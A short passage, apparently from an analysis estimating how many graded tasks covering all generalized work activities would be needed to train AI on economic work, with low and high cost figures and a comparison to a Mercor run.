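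The lowest value for every input gives 41 generalized work activities with 15 graded tasks each, or 615 tasks for the whole economy, costing $123,000. Mercor's latest run used more than three times as many tasks for three professions. The highest values give 5.65 million graded tasks costing $11.3 billion, but this estimate assumes that training on one task statement doesn't help with any other, which the training experiments contradict.
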